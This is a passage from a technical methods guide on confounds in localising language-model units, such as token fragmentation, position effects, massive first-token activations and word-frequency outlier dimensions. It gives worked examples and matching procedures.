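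A comparison of languages provides evidence that fragmentation moves a localisation result. In *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. For each layer of seven models, they fitted a regression to predict brain activity from that layer's activations, and noted which layer predicted best. In XLM-R, a 24-layer multilingual model, the best layer was 15 for English and French but 18 for Chinese. XLM-R's tokeniser produces 2.4 tokens per Chinese word and 1.4 per English word.

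In a statistical model of the best layer, Chinese came 1.8 layers later than English. When Guo and colleagues added the logarithm of tokens per word as a predictor, the shift fell to 0.7 layers. Fragmentation therefore accounts for (1.8 − 0.7)/1.8, or about 60%, of the shift, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 76%. (These figures refer to the estimate of 1.8 layers, which is smaller than the three-layer gap between the peaks in XLM-R.)

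Guo and colleagues call the 60% an upper bound, because tokens per word also correlate with how much information each word carries. The study covers three languages and only Chinese has a late peak, so a regression can't easily separate fragmentation from everything else particular to Chinese. Each language's recordings also come from a different institution. In addition, the study identifies the layer that best predicts brain activity, whereas a localiser uses a contrast to identify units. Still, the direction of the result fits what Busigin and Pinter found by intervening in the model. A direct test would run a localiser before and after matching fragmentation, and compare the share of located units in each layer.

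### Ways to equalise token count

Truncation is the quickest remedy, and it works better when the cut falls at the end of an item, so that no input stops inside a nonword. The token counts then vary slightly, and the sentences still contain more items than the lists.

Padding adds filler tokens to the shorter inputs so that a model can process inputs of different lengths together, but it doesn't remove the confound. Software normally masks the filler to keep it from affecting the real tokens, so the model still processes a 14-token sentence padded to 24 tokens as a 14-token sentence. Without a mask, the filler becomes part of the text, and the sentences contain more of it than the nonword lists do.

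**Exact matching** pairs each sentence with a nonword list that has the same total number of tokens. At two tokens per nonword, the 14-token sentence above would get a list of seven nonwords. This leaves no item unfinished, but it discards candidates that have no partner and compares twelve words with seven nonwords. Truncation has the same limitation, because equal token totals mean unequal numbers of items as long as words and nonwords fragment differently. Matching all three quantities requires changing how the items split.

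Under a token budget, each nonword has the same number of tokens as the word it replaces. The shuffling method of Kaplan and colleagues can be a starting point.

1. Tokenise the sentences and record the number of tokens in each word.
2. Tokenise a large collection of multi-token words and sort the pieces by position (first, middle or last).
3. For each word in a sentence, draw the same number of pieces from the corresponding positions and join them.
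4. Tokenise the finished list as a single string. Replace any nonword that turns out to be a real word or whose number of tokens has changed.

The last step is necessary because pieces can merge when they are joined. In the small vocabulary above, joining "t" and "he" produces "the", which is one token and a real word.

One-token words, which make up most of an ordinary sentence, are a problem for this method. A one-token nonword has to be a vocabulary entry that isn't a word, such as "Hawai". In the training data, that piece will nearly always have preceded an "i", so it is hardly meaningless and probably activates much of what the model has learned about Hawaii. The method works better if the sentences contain words that split into several tokens.

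Using rare words in the sentences can bring their fragmentation closer to that of nonwords. White and Arase (2026) note in *FreqBLiMP* that rare words break into more pieces, and they provide many grammatical sentences built from such words ("These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman"). Models can still process these sentences. The accuracy of seven models at preferring grammatical to ungrammatical sentences fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the most common and the rarest vocabulary. Pairing these sentences with nonwords made to a token budget would equalise total tokens, number of items and fragmentation. But the target sentences are then unusual text, and the researcher has to check that rarity has not become a new difference between the sets.

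**Deliberate splitting** breaks a sentence into more tokens without changing its wording. The researcher replaces the normal tokens with a different sequence that spells the same text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) describes a procedure that draws at random from all possible tokenisations and leaves the system prompt in its normal form. For matching, the researcher should draw only from splits with the required number of tokens. If every substring of a seven-letter word were in the vocabulary, the word would have 2⁶ = 64 tokenisations with an average of four tokens, which is more than matching most nonwords requires.

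Splits of the same length can also affect the model very differently. Busigin and Pinter found that "ad/vanced" leads Llama-2-7B to nearly the same predictions as the intact word. After "advance/d", the model predicts continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had started a new word. Among the fifth of splits that the model assembled best, its top prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the worst fifth. A researcher who uses this remedy should therefore discard bad splits, or the target sentences will partly become nonword lists.

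Deliberate splitting is perhaps more useful as a diagnostic than as a remedy. Comparing sentences with split versions of the same sentences holds the text constant, so the units that differ most respond to fragmentation or its consequences. If many of these units are also among those located by contrasting sentences with nonword lists, the original contrast has a problem.

Using real words as controls avoids nonwords splitting into fragments. A scrambled sentence has almost the same tokens as the original, apart from changes in capitalization or at the start of the string, but because both contain real words, comparing them doesn't isolate word recognition. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* uses ungrammatical controls that also keep most of the wording, though changing the form of a single word can add or remove a token.

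| Remedy | Total tokens | Number of items | Tokens per item | Main remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Equal | Unequal | Unequal | Unfinished items and sentences |
| Padding with a mask | Unequal | Equal | Unequal | Amount of real text |
| Exact matching of totals | Equal | Unequal | Unequal | Number of words or nonwords in the context |
| Nonwords made to a token budget | Equal | Equal | Equal | How well each piece predicts the next |
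| The same, with rare words in the sentences | Equal | Equal | Equal | Word rarity, and how well pieces predict each other |
| Deliberately split words | Equal | Equal | Equal | Token sequences that are unusual in training data |
| Scrambled sentences | Equal | Equal | Equal | Predictability of the word order |

Combining rare-word sentences with a token budget leaves the fewest length differences between word and nonword inputs. Scrambled sentences are simpler and match more closely, if the research question allows them. None of these methods equalises surprisal, which for an item of several tokens depends on how the model's probabilities for the pieces combine.

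### Repeating the match for each tokeniser

Two sets that match for one model may not match for another, because a tokeniser's merges depend on its training text and vocabulary size. Llama-2-7b has about 32,000 tokens and Llama-3-8b about 128,000, so Llama-3-8b has single tokens for many words that Llama-2-7b splits. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compared ten tokenisers on eight kinds of text and found significant variation across both. It also rejects the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of a word. Researchers should therefore count tokens with the tokeniser of the model they are studying rather than estimate them from words.

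With a fixed limit of 12 tokens, models with different tokenisers receive different portions of the same nonword list. This complicates comparisons between models, such as the finding that disabling the top 0.125% of units did far more damage to LLaMA-2-7B than to LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many differences between the models, including their training, could explain the gap, but their localisers also ran on different text.

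A study of several models can build a separate matched set for each tokeniser, which gives the closest match but means the models no longer receive the same stimuli. It can instead keep only the pairs that match under every tokeniser, which makes the models comparable but shrinks the set with each tokeniser added. If enough pairs remain, the common set is preferable for claims about differences between models. Claims about a single model don't require pairs to match under other tokenisers, so a separate set is better because it avoids discarding usable pairs.

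## Aligning token positions and choosing where to read activations

Even when inputs have equal token counts, the researcher has to choose a token position to read activations from or combine several. A model computes a value for every unit at every token, so a 12-token input yields 12 values per unit, while a localising contrast needs only one. The same word can produce very different values at different positions.

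### Why the same word differs between positions

Position encoding is one reason the same token can have different activations at different positions. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so the input to the first block differs between "dog" in third place and "dog" in tenth. The rotary encoding in Llama models changes how strongly tokens attend to one another but adds nothing directly to their activations.

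Token positions also differ in how much context they have. Attention at each position can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the tenth token can combine information from nine others, but the second from only one. Later text doesn't affect a token's activations.

The first token is a special case because it can attend only to itself. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations are extremely large, most consistently at the first token. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the median activation is about 0.2 in size. The largest averages 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141, and the second largest averages −1,507. When the researchers replaced these values with their averages, the model performed as well as before, so the values act much like constants.

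*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the spikes arise. The first token can attend only to itself, so it goes through the same linear transformation in every prompt. This moves its activations towards a direction that the feedforward network of an early layer amplifies, and the network's output in a few units grows with the square of the alignment. Almost any token can produce a spike in first position, as 127,956 of the 128,256 vocabulary entries do in Llama 3 8B, but entries rarely produce one elsewhere. Periods and newlines can produce one later in a text because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, much like the first token.

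Sun, Chen and colleagues sort models by where the spikes occur:

| Location of spikes | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and first period or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, punctuation and some words such as "and" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

The size of the spikes depends on the model's design. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a maximum of 17,536, at the first token, for a standard Pythia-410M, and 378 for a version that multiplies attention's output by a learned gate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in how they normalise activations. The largest activation was 3,818 in the usual design and between 92 and 520 in three alternatives, which predicted text equally well. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention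 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the token with the largest activation changes more often from one layer to the next in models that mix ordinary attention with a linear form that needs less computation.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports a different pattern in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, with massive activations at every token. These may be different units from those that spike at the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues identified 10 units in LLaMA2-7B that are large at many tokens, none of which had a first-token spike. The distinction matters for averaging, because a unit that is equally large at every token has the same average whatever the input's length. A researcher should therefore plot activations by position for the model under study before choosing how to read them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations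 in LLMs* (2025) plots the largest activations in each layer for 18 models, including LLaMA-2-7B, Gemma-7B and Falcon-7B.

### How averaging turns length into selectivity

Suppose a unit's activation is 2,400 at the first token and 0 at every other token. If the target inputs have 12 tokens and the controls have 24, the unit's average activation is 2,400/12 = 200 on the targets and 2,400/24 = 100 on the controls. The unit looks twice as active on the targets only because they are shorter.

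The next table compares this spike unit with a steady unit, whose activation is 1 at every token, and a rising unit, whose activation is 0.1 times the token's position. Each cell gives the reading for a 12-token input, then for a 24-token input.

| Reading | Spike unit | Steady unit | Rising unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 200, 100 | 1, 1 | 0.65, 1.25 |
| Average without the first token | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.7, 1.3 |
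| Sum over all tokens | 2,400, 2,400 | 12, 24 | 7.8, 30 |
| Final token | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.2, 2.4 |

Leaving the first token out of the average corrects for the spike unit. No choice of where to read activations corrects for the rising unit, so a model with units that track position requires either inputs of equal length or a correction that subtracts the average activation at each position.

These units are troublesome because their first-token value varies so little. Their average over an input then depends almost entirely on the input's length, and their t-value is close to the one that the researcher would get by comparing the lengths themselves. A large spike alone doesn't produce a large t-value, because t divides the difference between the means by the spread within each set. When the target inputs are shorter, the units with large positive spikes get higher t-values, and when they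 are longer, the units with large negative spikes do.

The spikes occupy few units. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in two coordinates from layer 2 to layer 30, or 58 units if each layer counts separately. That is about 4% of the 1,310 units that a top-1% cutoff selects. They could still have a large effect on an ablation test, because disabling a unit normally sets it to zero at every token, including the first. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. If a length difference puts such units in the located set, disabling that set could severely damage the model, whatever capability the researcher was trying to locate.

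### Reading the final token or averaging

EleutherAI's *attention probes* describes averaging over tokens and reading the last token as the usual ways to summarise a sequence. AlKhamissi and colleagues read the last token in their language localiser and average over tokens in their arithmetic and false-belief localisers, so first-token spikes can enter only those two averages.

The final token is the only one whose activations can reflect the entire input. But its activations also depend on which token it is and on the model's next-token prediction, so a set of sentences that end in nouns could differ from a set that end in verbs for that reason alone. Averaging across tokens makes the result less dependent on any one token and can include processing in the middle of a text. The drawback is that the average also includes early tokens, which the model processes before it reaches the part of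 the input that matters.

EleutherAI proposes using a small attention layer to learn how much weight to give each position. This suits a classifier built to detect a property. In a localising contrast, learned weighting could be harmful, because weights trained to separate targets from controls may favour whichever position best reveals a confound. Choosing the position in advance, based on what the model must have processed by that point, avoids this.

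### Length in the arithmetic and false-belief localisers

The hard problems in the arithmetic localiser use larger numbers than the easy ones, so they have more digits. Including the answers, the printed hard example has nine digits (151 + 192 = 343) and the easy one has five (7 + 15 = 22). The tokeniser determines whether the extra digits make the prompts longer. Llama-2's tokeniser gives each digit its own token, so the hard prompts are longer. Llama-3's tokeniser groups up to three digits, so a number takes one token in either set and the lengths should be nearly equal.

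If a tokeniser separates digits and the rest of each prompt takes nine tokens, the hard problem has 18 tokens and the easy one has 14. The unit with a spike of 2,400 then averages 133 on the hard problem and 171 on the easy one, so it appears to respond more to easy arithmetic and the localiser does not select it. A unit with a spike of −1,500 averages −83 on the hard problem and −107 on the easy one. Its average is 24 higher on the hard problem, so it looks selective for difficulty.

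This difference would be highly consistent. All prompts begin with the same word, so the first-token value doesn't vary. Under the sampling rules of AlKhamissi and colleagues, and ignoring minus signs, hard items average about 8.4 digits and easy items about 4.7, with a standard deviation of less than one digit in each set. With 100 items per set, a unit whose average varied only with length would have a t-value with a magnitude of about 30.

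Many more units could be sensitive to the share of digits among the tokens. Digits make up 50% of the 18 tokens in the hard example and 36% of the 14 in the easy one. A unit that is active on any digit would have a higher average activation on the hard problems, even if it had no role in calculation.

The false-belief localiser has only 10 stories in each set, so chance differences in length are likely. Two sets of this size drawn at random from stories of the same average length would differ in mean length by more than 0.45 standard deviations about a third of the time. The printed pair is well matched in word count, with stories of 38 and 36 words and questions of 10 words each. But the false-belief story has three sentences and the photograph story has two, which could matter in a model with spikes at several periods.

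These prompts all open with the same 29-word instruction. Later text can't affect activations over the instruction, so each unit's activations there are identical in all 20 prompts, but the instruction makes up a larger share of a shorter prompt. Suppose the instruction is 40 tokens long, and a unit has an activation of 1 on those tokens and 0 afterwards. Its average is 0.40 in a 100-token prompt and 0.33 in a 120-token prompt. Prompt length will affect the average of any unit that responds differently to the instruction and the story, not only the few units with spikes.

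AlKhamissi and colleagues give no token lengths for the stories. Jamaa and colleagues used both sets of stimuli and also averaged along the token sequence, so the same check applies to their work. Length is a possible confound in both studies, but nobody has shown that it changed which units either study selected. A researcher could test this by tabulating the lengths under each model's tokeniser and repeating the contrast with activations read in a different way.

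A good alternative would be to end every prompt at "Answer:" and read the activations at the colon. The colon is the same token in both sets and comes after the whole problem, and the measurement no longer includes the answer. The colon's position would still vary with the length of the problem. Comparing three-digit arithmetic problems with and without carrying would remove that variation too.

### Padding, start-of-text tokens and templates

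Padding can cause code to read or drop the wrong tokens. If the padding comes after the text, the last position in the array is padding for every input except the longest, so code that reads the last position returns a meaningless value for those inputs. If the padding comes before the text, the last position is correct, but code that drops position 0 to avoid the spike drops a padding token and keeps the real first token. In a model with learned positions, such as GPT-2, padding at the start also shifts the text's position codes unless the software renumbers them.

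Averages must cover only real tokens, as they do in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*. The simplest precaution is to run each input separately without padding. A localiser has a few hundred short inputs, so the extra computing time is small.

Some tokenisers add a start-of-text token automatically and others don't. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that this can change where massive activations occur. Without the start-of-text token, Mistral-7B has them at the first period and not at the first position. When the token comes first, they occur there instead of at the period. When the token comes after the first period, they occur at both. Llama-2 has them at the first position whether or not the start-of-text token is there. If a researcher runs Mistral-7B without the start-of-text token and only the target inputs contain a period, averaging activations over tokens would single out units that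 respond to punctuation.

Using the start-of-text token for every input and leaving it out of the average avoids this. Removing the token from the input may change how the model processes the rest of the text, because later tokens attend to it. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first token receives 89% of all attention on average in the second block of LLaMA-3.2-1B, and about 46% when an intervention suppresses the massive activations.

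Input to a chat model normally follows a template, with fixed text before and after the user's message. The fixed text at the end is useful because it gives every input the same final token. The fixed text at the start affects averages in the same way as the instruction in the belief stories, so the average should cover only the message.

### Placing the critical token in the same position

For many questions, one word, such as the verb that makes a sentence ungrammatical, matters more than the rest. Reading activations at that word avoids most of the problems with averages if the word has the same position in both members of a pair.

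1. Mark the critical word in each input. If it has several tokens, mark the last, where the model has all its pieces.
2. Count the tokens before it, including the template and any start-of-text token.
3. If the counts differ within a pair, replace an earlier word with one that has the required number of tokens, or discard the pair.
4. Print the token at the chosen position for every input, to catch errors of counting.

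The text after the critical word can be any length, since it doesn't affect the activations read at that word. This keeps many pairs that exact matching on total length would discard. Adding neutral words to the start of the shorter input also aligns the positions, but it is less attractive because it gives one input context that the other lacks. If exact alignment leaves too few pairs, the researcher can let the position vary but keep its distribution the same in both sets.

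### Finding circuits in inputs of unequal length

Alignment is harder when the researcher wants to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections between them that is enough for the model to perform a task. To score a connection, the researcher replaces the information it carries with information from a different input and measures how much the model's answer changes. Automatic methods estimate this change from gradients and commonly add up each connection's scores over all positions.

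Summing scores across token positions can hide an important connection. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −95 at another totals only 5, so it ranks below one that scores 3 at each of ten positions, which totals 30. A connection that scores 20 at a single position and 0 elsewhere would also rank below the one that totals 30, despite having a much larger effect at that position.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both problems in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Summing absolute scores, so that positive and negative scores could not cancel, changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. Ranking connections by their largest score at any position, instead of by the sum of their absolute scores, changed 17.5%. Repeating the same ranking on different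 subsets of the data changed less than 4%, so most of the difference comes from how the method treats position.

Their own method scores each connection separately at each position and includes the attention connections that carry information between positions. They tried it on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. These prompts all have the same number of tokens, and each position has the same meaning in every prompt. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

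In other datasets, tokens don't line up as well across inputs. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each input into labelled spans, using what they call a schema. "War" and "Black Plague" would both be labelled "subject", although they differ in length. The method adds up the scores of all connections between two spans, averages these totals over inputs, and builds the circuit from spans instead of tokens. To test the circuit on an input, it converts the spans back into that input's tokens.

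A language model can write the schema and apply it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this reliably, while Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o produced too many invalid labellings. The schemas worked better when the prompt also marked the tokens that most influenced the answer. With these marks, the schema for the year task separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human-made schema did, instead of putting all four in one span. On the tasks tested, circuits from schemas written with the marks were about as faithful as those from human-made schemas.

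The method requires every input to have the same spans in the same order. Adding scores within a span could also bring back the original problem on a smaller scale, because positive and negative scores can still cancel and a longer span contributes more connections to the total. Even with a schema, some tasks don't suit some models. For example, Haklay and colleagues ran the year task only on GPT-2 small because Llama-3-8B's tokeniser was incompatible with it.

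Spans could also improve localisers that average over tokens, though Haklay and colleagues did not test this. For the belief stories, a researcher could average each unit's activations separately over the instruction, the story and the question, and run the contrast on each span. The instruction's activations should be identical in every prompt, so any difference there would reveal a mistake in the code. A longer story would no longer reduce the weight of the instruction, and a difference that appears only on the question would no longer be lost in an average over the whole prompt.

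## Matching word and token frequency

Inputs with equal token counts and aligned positions can still differ in how common their words are. A researcher can look up the Zipf value of every word in a sentence, but nonwords have no entry. The researcher therefore has to decide which kind of frequency to measure before matching the inputs.

### Three measures of frequency

A word's frequency in a reference corpus is the number of times it occurs in a large collection of text. Software such as wordfreq provides these frequencies as Zipf scores, without access to the model. The choice of corpus may make little difference. The two Spanish frequency lists that Portillo López (2026) used in *From Exposure to Expectation* correlate at 0.95, although one comes from subtitles.

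A word's frequency in the training data is closer to what shaped the model, but developers often keep that text private. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, estimated frequencies from Wikipedia articles because only three of the eight models they studied have public training data. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) uses token counts from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training corpus, to study GPT-2. Such substitutes will be least accurate for words from specialised text. For example, "struct" is far more common in training data that includes a lot of computer code than in subtitles.

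Token frequency is the number of times a vocabulary entry occurs in the tokenised corpus. It can differ greatly from word frequency, even in the five-word sample used earlier to illustrate byte-pair encoding. The table gives the counts after the four merges.

| String | Occurrences as a word | Tokens | Occurrences of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10 | the | 14 |
| then | 4 | the/n | 14, 7 |
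| hen | 3 | he/n | 3, 7 |
| dothe (a nonword) | 0 | do/the | 2, 14 |

"Dothe" never occurs, but its tokens occur 8 times on average, compared with 5 for the tokens of the real word "hen". The token "the" is more frequent than the word "the" because it also appears inside "then".

Nonwords cannot match sentences on word frequency, because having a frequency near zero is part of being a nonword. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, so researchers have to substitute a floor (Portillo López adds one to every count), and the apparent gap between words and nonwords depends partly on that floor. With nonword controls, researchers can therefore match only token frequency. The shuffling method of Kaplan and colleagues matches it exactly, because it builds the nonwords from the tokens of the comparison words. With real-word controls, researchers can match word frequency too, but should still check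 the tokens, because two words with the same Zipf value may split into tokens differently.

Token counts have to refer to the exact vocabulary entry. Many tokenisers include the preceding space in a token, so "he" at the start of a word and "he" inside one are different entries with different frequencies.

### Components that respond to frequency

Some components respond to the frequency of the token the model is reading, and others to the frequency of the token it is about to predict. The earliest evidence is about tokens being read and comes from BERT, an older model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

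*BERT Busters* (2021) reported that changing less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters, all in a few outlier dimensions, could severely disrupt it. Outlier dimensions are coordinates with unusually large weights in layer after layer. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment on two such dimensions in BERT-base. Disabling both lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while disabling two random dimensions left it at 84.5%. The contrast is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the paper counted a dimension as an outlier only if disabling it did unusual damage on this test.

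Activation size in both dimensions correlated with how often the current token occurs in text similar to BERT's training data. For one dimension, the correlation was strongest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the dimension also did the most harm. For the other, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but disabling the dimension did the most harm in the late ones, so sensitivity to frequency does not fully explain the harm.

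To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues trained small BERT models from scratch, including one on text in which they had replaced many occurrences of common tokens with rare ones. Disabling that model's most damaging outlier lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 points for a model trained on ordinary text. This suggests that uneven token frequencies contribute to outliers. However, the model trained on altered text was also less accurate with nothing disabled (76.8% against 79.6%), and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the difference.

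Macocco and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight newer models that, like those in the localiser studies, predict the next token. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its activation was among the most extreme 1% in the layer for at least half of 50,000 texts. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions. Setting 12 of them to zero in Llama-3-8B lowered next-token accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8%, and setting 38 to zero in Qwen-14B lowered it from 49.9% to 32.2%. Setting the same number of random dimensions to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

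These dimensions mostly favour common tokens. When the researchers kept only the 36 outliers in Pythia-12B and set the rest of the layer to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 texts. When they removed only the outliers, the model predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. This happens because the outliers add about 5 to the logit of "the" (the score that the model converts into a probability), even in contexts where the model goes on to predict "States". The other dimensions have to outweigh this nearly constant boost whenever a rarer token fits better.

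The pattern held in five of the eight models. Removing the outliers reduced performance by less than half a point in OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B. In StableLM-12B, it reduced performance by 19 points but made the predictions less varied. BERT didn't fit the pattern either, as it predicted common tokens more often after Puccetti and colleagues disabled its outliers. Researchers therefore can't assume that an outlier dimension favours frequent tokens without testing it in the model they are studying.

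Neurons in the last feedforward network can also adjust predictions by frequency. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the measurement while holding constant the part of the logits that follows token frequency. The change became much smaller for some neurons, which means they act largely through that part. These token-frequency neurons occur in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 Small. One suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which brings the output closer to the actual token frequencies because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

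Liu and colleagues ranked neurons of the same kind in GPT-2 and Pythia models by how much they influenced the prediction of rare tokens. About 1% of the neurons had far more influence than expected from the rest of the ranking. They found no such group for common tokens.

| Component | Frequency it relates to | Can a search of block outputs select it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimensions in BERT | Token being read | Yes |
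| Outlier dimensions in the last layer | Token being predicted | Yes |
| Token-frequency neurons | Token being predicted | No, but they affect the last block's output |
| Neurons with a large influence on rare tokens | Token being predicted | No, but they affect the last block's output |

### How they could enter a located set

AlKhamissi and colleagues and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* both include the last block in their search. As with first-token spikes, an extreme activation alone doesn't get a unit selected. For example, a dimension that stays close to 30 on every input shows almost no difference between sentences and nonword lists.

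A dimension is selected only if its activations vary with something that differs between the two sets of inputs. In Pythia-12B, Macocco and colleagues found that the activations of many outlier dimensions correlate with the frequency of the token the model predicts, while correlations for other dimensions cluster around zero. At the end of a complete sentence, a model will often predict a full stop or another common token. When a list of nonwords is cut off partway through "elibonce", it may predict a rarer word fragment. An outlier dimension could therefore have a large t-value even if the tokens in the two sets were equally frequent.

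The researcher can check for this by calculating the expected Zipf value of the next token, which is the average Zipf value across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. If the model gives 60% to a token with a Zipf value of 7 and 40% to one with a value of 4, the expected value is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8. The audit table should include this number for both sets, calculated at the position where the localiser reads activations.

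The outliers would make up a small part of most located sets. The 12 in Llama-3-8B are under 1% of the 1,310 units in the top 1%, but they would be 7% of the 163 units in the top 0.125%. Their effect on an ablation test could be larger than these shares suggest. Removing a contribution of 5 from the logit of "the" in Pythia-12B makes "the" about 150 times less likely relative to a token whose logit the outliers don't raise (e⁵ ≈ 148). This affects the model's choice between common and rare tokens in texts on any topic.

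On a grammar test, the damage could look like a loss of grammar. Suppose the logit of the grammatical word is 1 higher than that of the ungrammatical word, and the outlier dimensions contribute 2 more to the grammatical word because it is more common. Ablating those dimensions puts the ungrammatical word ahead by 1, so the model fails the item. If the grammatical word were the rarer of the two, the same ablation would increase its lead from 1 to 3. Scoring items with a more common grammatical word separately from items with a rarer one would therefore help distinguish a frequency effect from a loss of grammar.

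*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that AlKhamissi and colleagues may have detected and disabled outlier neurons instead of a language network. It also objects to setting units to zero, because this can push a model's activations outside their normal range and cause damage unrelated to the units' role. For example, setting a unit to zero is a drastic change if its value is always near 30. Replacing each value with the average, as Stolfo and colleagues did, would change such a unit very little.

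The objection is plausible, but it goes beyond the experiments. They show that some units track token frequency and that removing a few of these units can harm prediction in general. None shows that a contrast between sentences and nonword lists selects these units, or that they cause much of the damage when a researcher disables the located set. The first claim would be easy to test by listing a model's outlier dimensions and counting how many are in the located set.

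*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) located components sensitive to natural, hierarchical grammar and others sensitive to artificial rules based on word order. Only the natural grammar occurs in ordinary text, so the first group might simply have responded to familiar language. To check this, the study repeated its tests with "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but use invented words. Both groups depended mainly on grammatical structure and only slightly on meaning or familiarity, though some components responded to both structure and familiar language. The study used a different contrast from the language localiser's to find these components, so the result doesn't settle what the localiser finds.

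### Comparing circuits for common and rare words

If frequency affects which components a researcher finds, the same task should yield different components for common and rare words. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and the model had to copy the target. In the control prompts, other random words replaced the repeated five, so there was nothing to copy.

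All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture that reflected natural frequencies. Removing connections that had little effect on the output produced three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in total. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger.

But the differences had little to do with how the models copied. Connections found only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands, and in the four larger models, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions within one band gave different circuits. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The tests could have missed advantages of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points, and they did not cover individual units or token positions.

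If a researcher repeats a localiser with rarer words, a change in the selected units does not by itself show that frequency mattered, because a new sample of words as common as the originals might change the selection just as much. The researcher also needs to run the localiser on such a sample as a baseline.

Despite this result, controls may still need to be matched on frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues always took the target and control prompts from the same frequency band. In terms of the earlier equation, they changed the level of the confound but kept its imbalance near zero. They did not test a contrast with a large imbalance, such as one between common words and rare fragments.

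### What rare words do to grammatical judgements

Using rarer words in the target sentences brings them closer to nonwords, but it could also weaken the capability those sentences are meant to engage. FreqBLiMP, a benchmark by White and Arase, provides evidence on this. It has 1,000 new sentence pairs for each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms (types of grammatical contrast) in each of three frequency bands, or 201,000 pairs in total. Zipf values range from 3.5 to 5.5 in the common band, 2.4 to 3.2 in the rare band, and 1.2 to 2.2 in the rarest band. A word in the rarest band occurs between once in 6 million words and once in 63 million.

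Only the nouns, verbs and adjectives vary between bands. White and Arase tested Mistral-7B and three models each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4 families. A model is correct on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

Probability fell steadily as words became rarer in all seven base models (those without instruction training). The average log probability per word was 2.58 lower for the rarest words than for the most common, which makes each word about 13 times less likely, assuming natural logarithms. Accuracy changed much less, as the table shows in percentages and percentage points.

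| Base model | Common words | Rarest words | Change | Change after length matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3 | 76.4 | −1.9 | −3.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6 | 76.0 | −2.6 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7 | 73.9 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 74.5 | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5 | 77.7 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1 | 77.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3 | 75.7 | −1.6 | −2.3 |

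The last column comes from a check on token length. The sentences average just under eight words in both bands, but the common ones average 9.7 tokens and the rarest 14.0. White and Arase therefore paired items from the two bands whose token counts differed by at most one. This kept about a third of the pairs, and the average fall in accuracy grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points. Requiring exactly equal counts kept 20.7% of the pairs and gave a fall of 2.7 points. Longer token sequences therefore don't explain the fall. Matching discards most items and keeps a different subset for each model, so the larger figures are not better estimates of the frequency effect.

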